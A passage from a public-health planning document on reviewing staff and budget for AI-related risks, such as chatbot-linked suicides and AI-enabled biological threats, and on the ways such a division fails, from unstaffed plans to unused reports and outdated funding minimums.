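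Staff can't change jobs every six months, so the department could change posts at the March review, in time for a budget year that starts in July. In September it would move only contracts, overtime and uncommitted money. At the September 2027 review, it could use California's first reports from companies on suicide referrals.

At each review, staff should check whether new evidence has moved the estimated chance of a catastrophe past 0.4, 1.33 or 3 times the old estimate. They should check the estimate of chatbot suicides in the same way, because a tenfold fall in it would change the division as much as a tenfold rise in the pandemic estimate. They should also delete triggers that no longer make sense.

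### How the division goes wrong

The most common failure is probably planning for a risk without assigning staff to it. According to Chaplin, a 2021 analysis found that local health departments needed at least 54,000 more full-time posts, an increase of 70%, to provide a minimum set of services. An understaffed department can easily add "monitor AI-enabled biological threats" to somebody's job description and leave the rest of the job unchanged. Signs of this failure include a plan that names an office instead of a person, and staff who cannot say how many hours they spent on the risk last month. Unfilled posts are also a warning, since Chaplin reports that unstable grants discourage people from applying.

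News coverage can also draw staff away from planned work. After a teenager's death leads the news, for example, the pandemic planner may spend the next month answering questions about chatbots. Some of this is unavoidable, because residents and legislators deserve answers. The department can check for it by comparing staff hours with its record of triggers. If staff repeatedly change tasks in weeks without a trigger, the department is setting its priorities by the news. A director who still wants to respond to the news should set an end date for the extra work.

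Departments also collect reports they never use. A warning sign is that nobody can name a decision a report changed. Before asking for data, the department should write down which result would make it act differently and who will read the report within a month after it arrives. If no result would change anything, it should stop collecting the data, which also saves work for the hospitals and companies that supply them.

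A minimum can stay in place after the need for it has gone, as the plan to vaccinate emergency workers against smallpox in advance did. The $400,000 for chatbots could also become unnecessary if companies adopted safeguards that trials had shown to work, or if a federal regulator took over the testing. Signs that a minimum is no longer needed include a work plan copied from the year before, a rush to spend money in the last month, and a team that defends its budget by the size of the problem instead of by what it did. Each minimum should expire after two years unless the team can name the work that would stop without it. Two years without a catastrophe is no reason to let the preparedness minimum expire, because even with a 1% annual risk, about 98% of two-year periods would pass without one.
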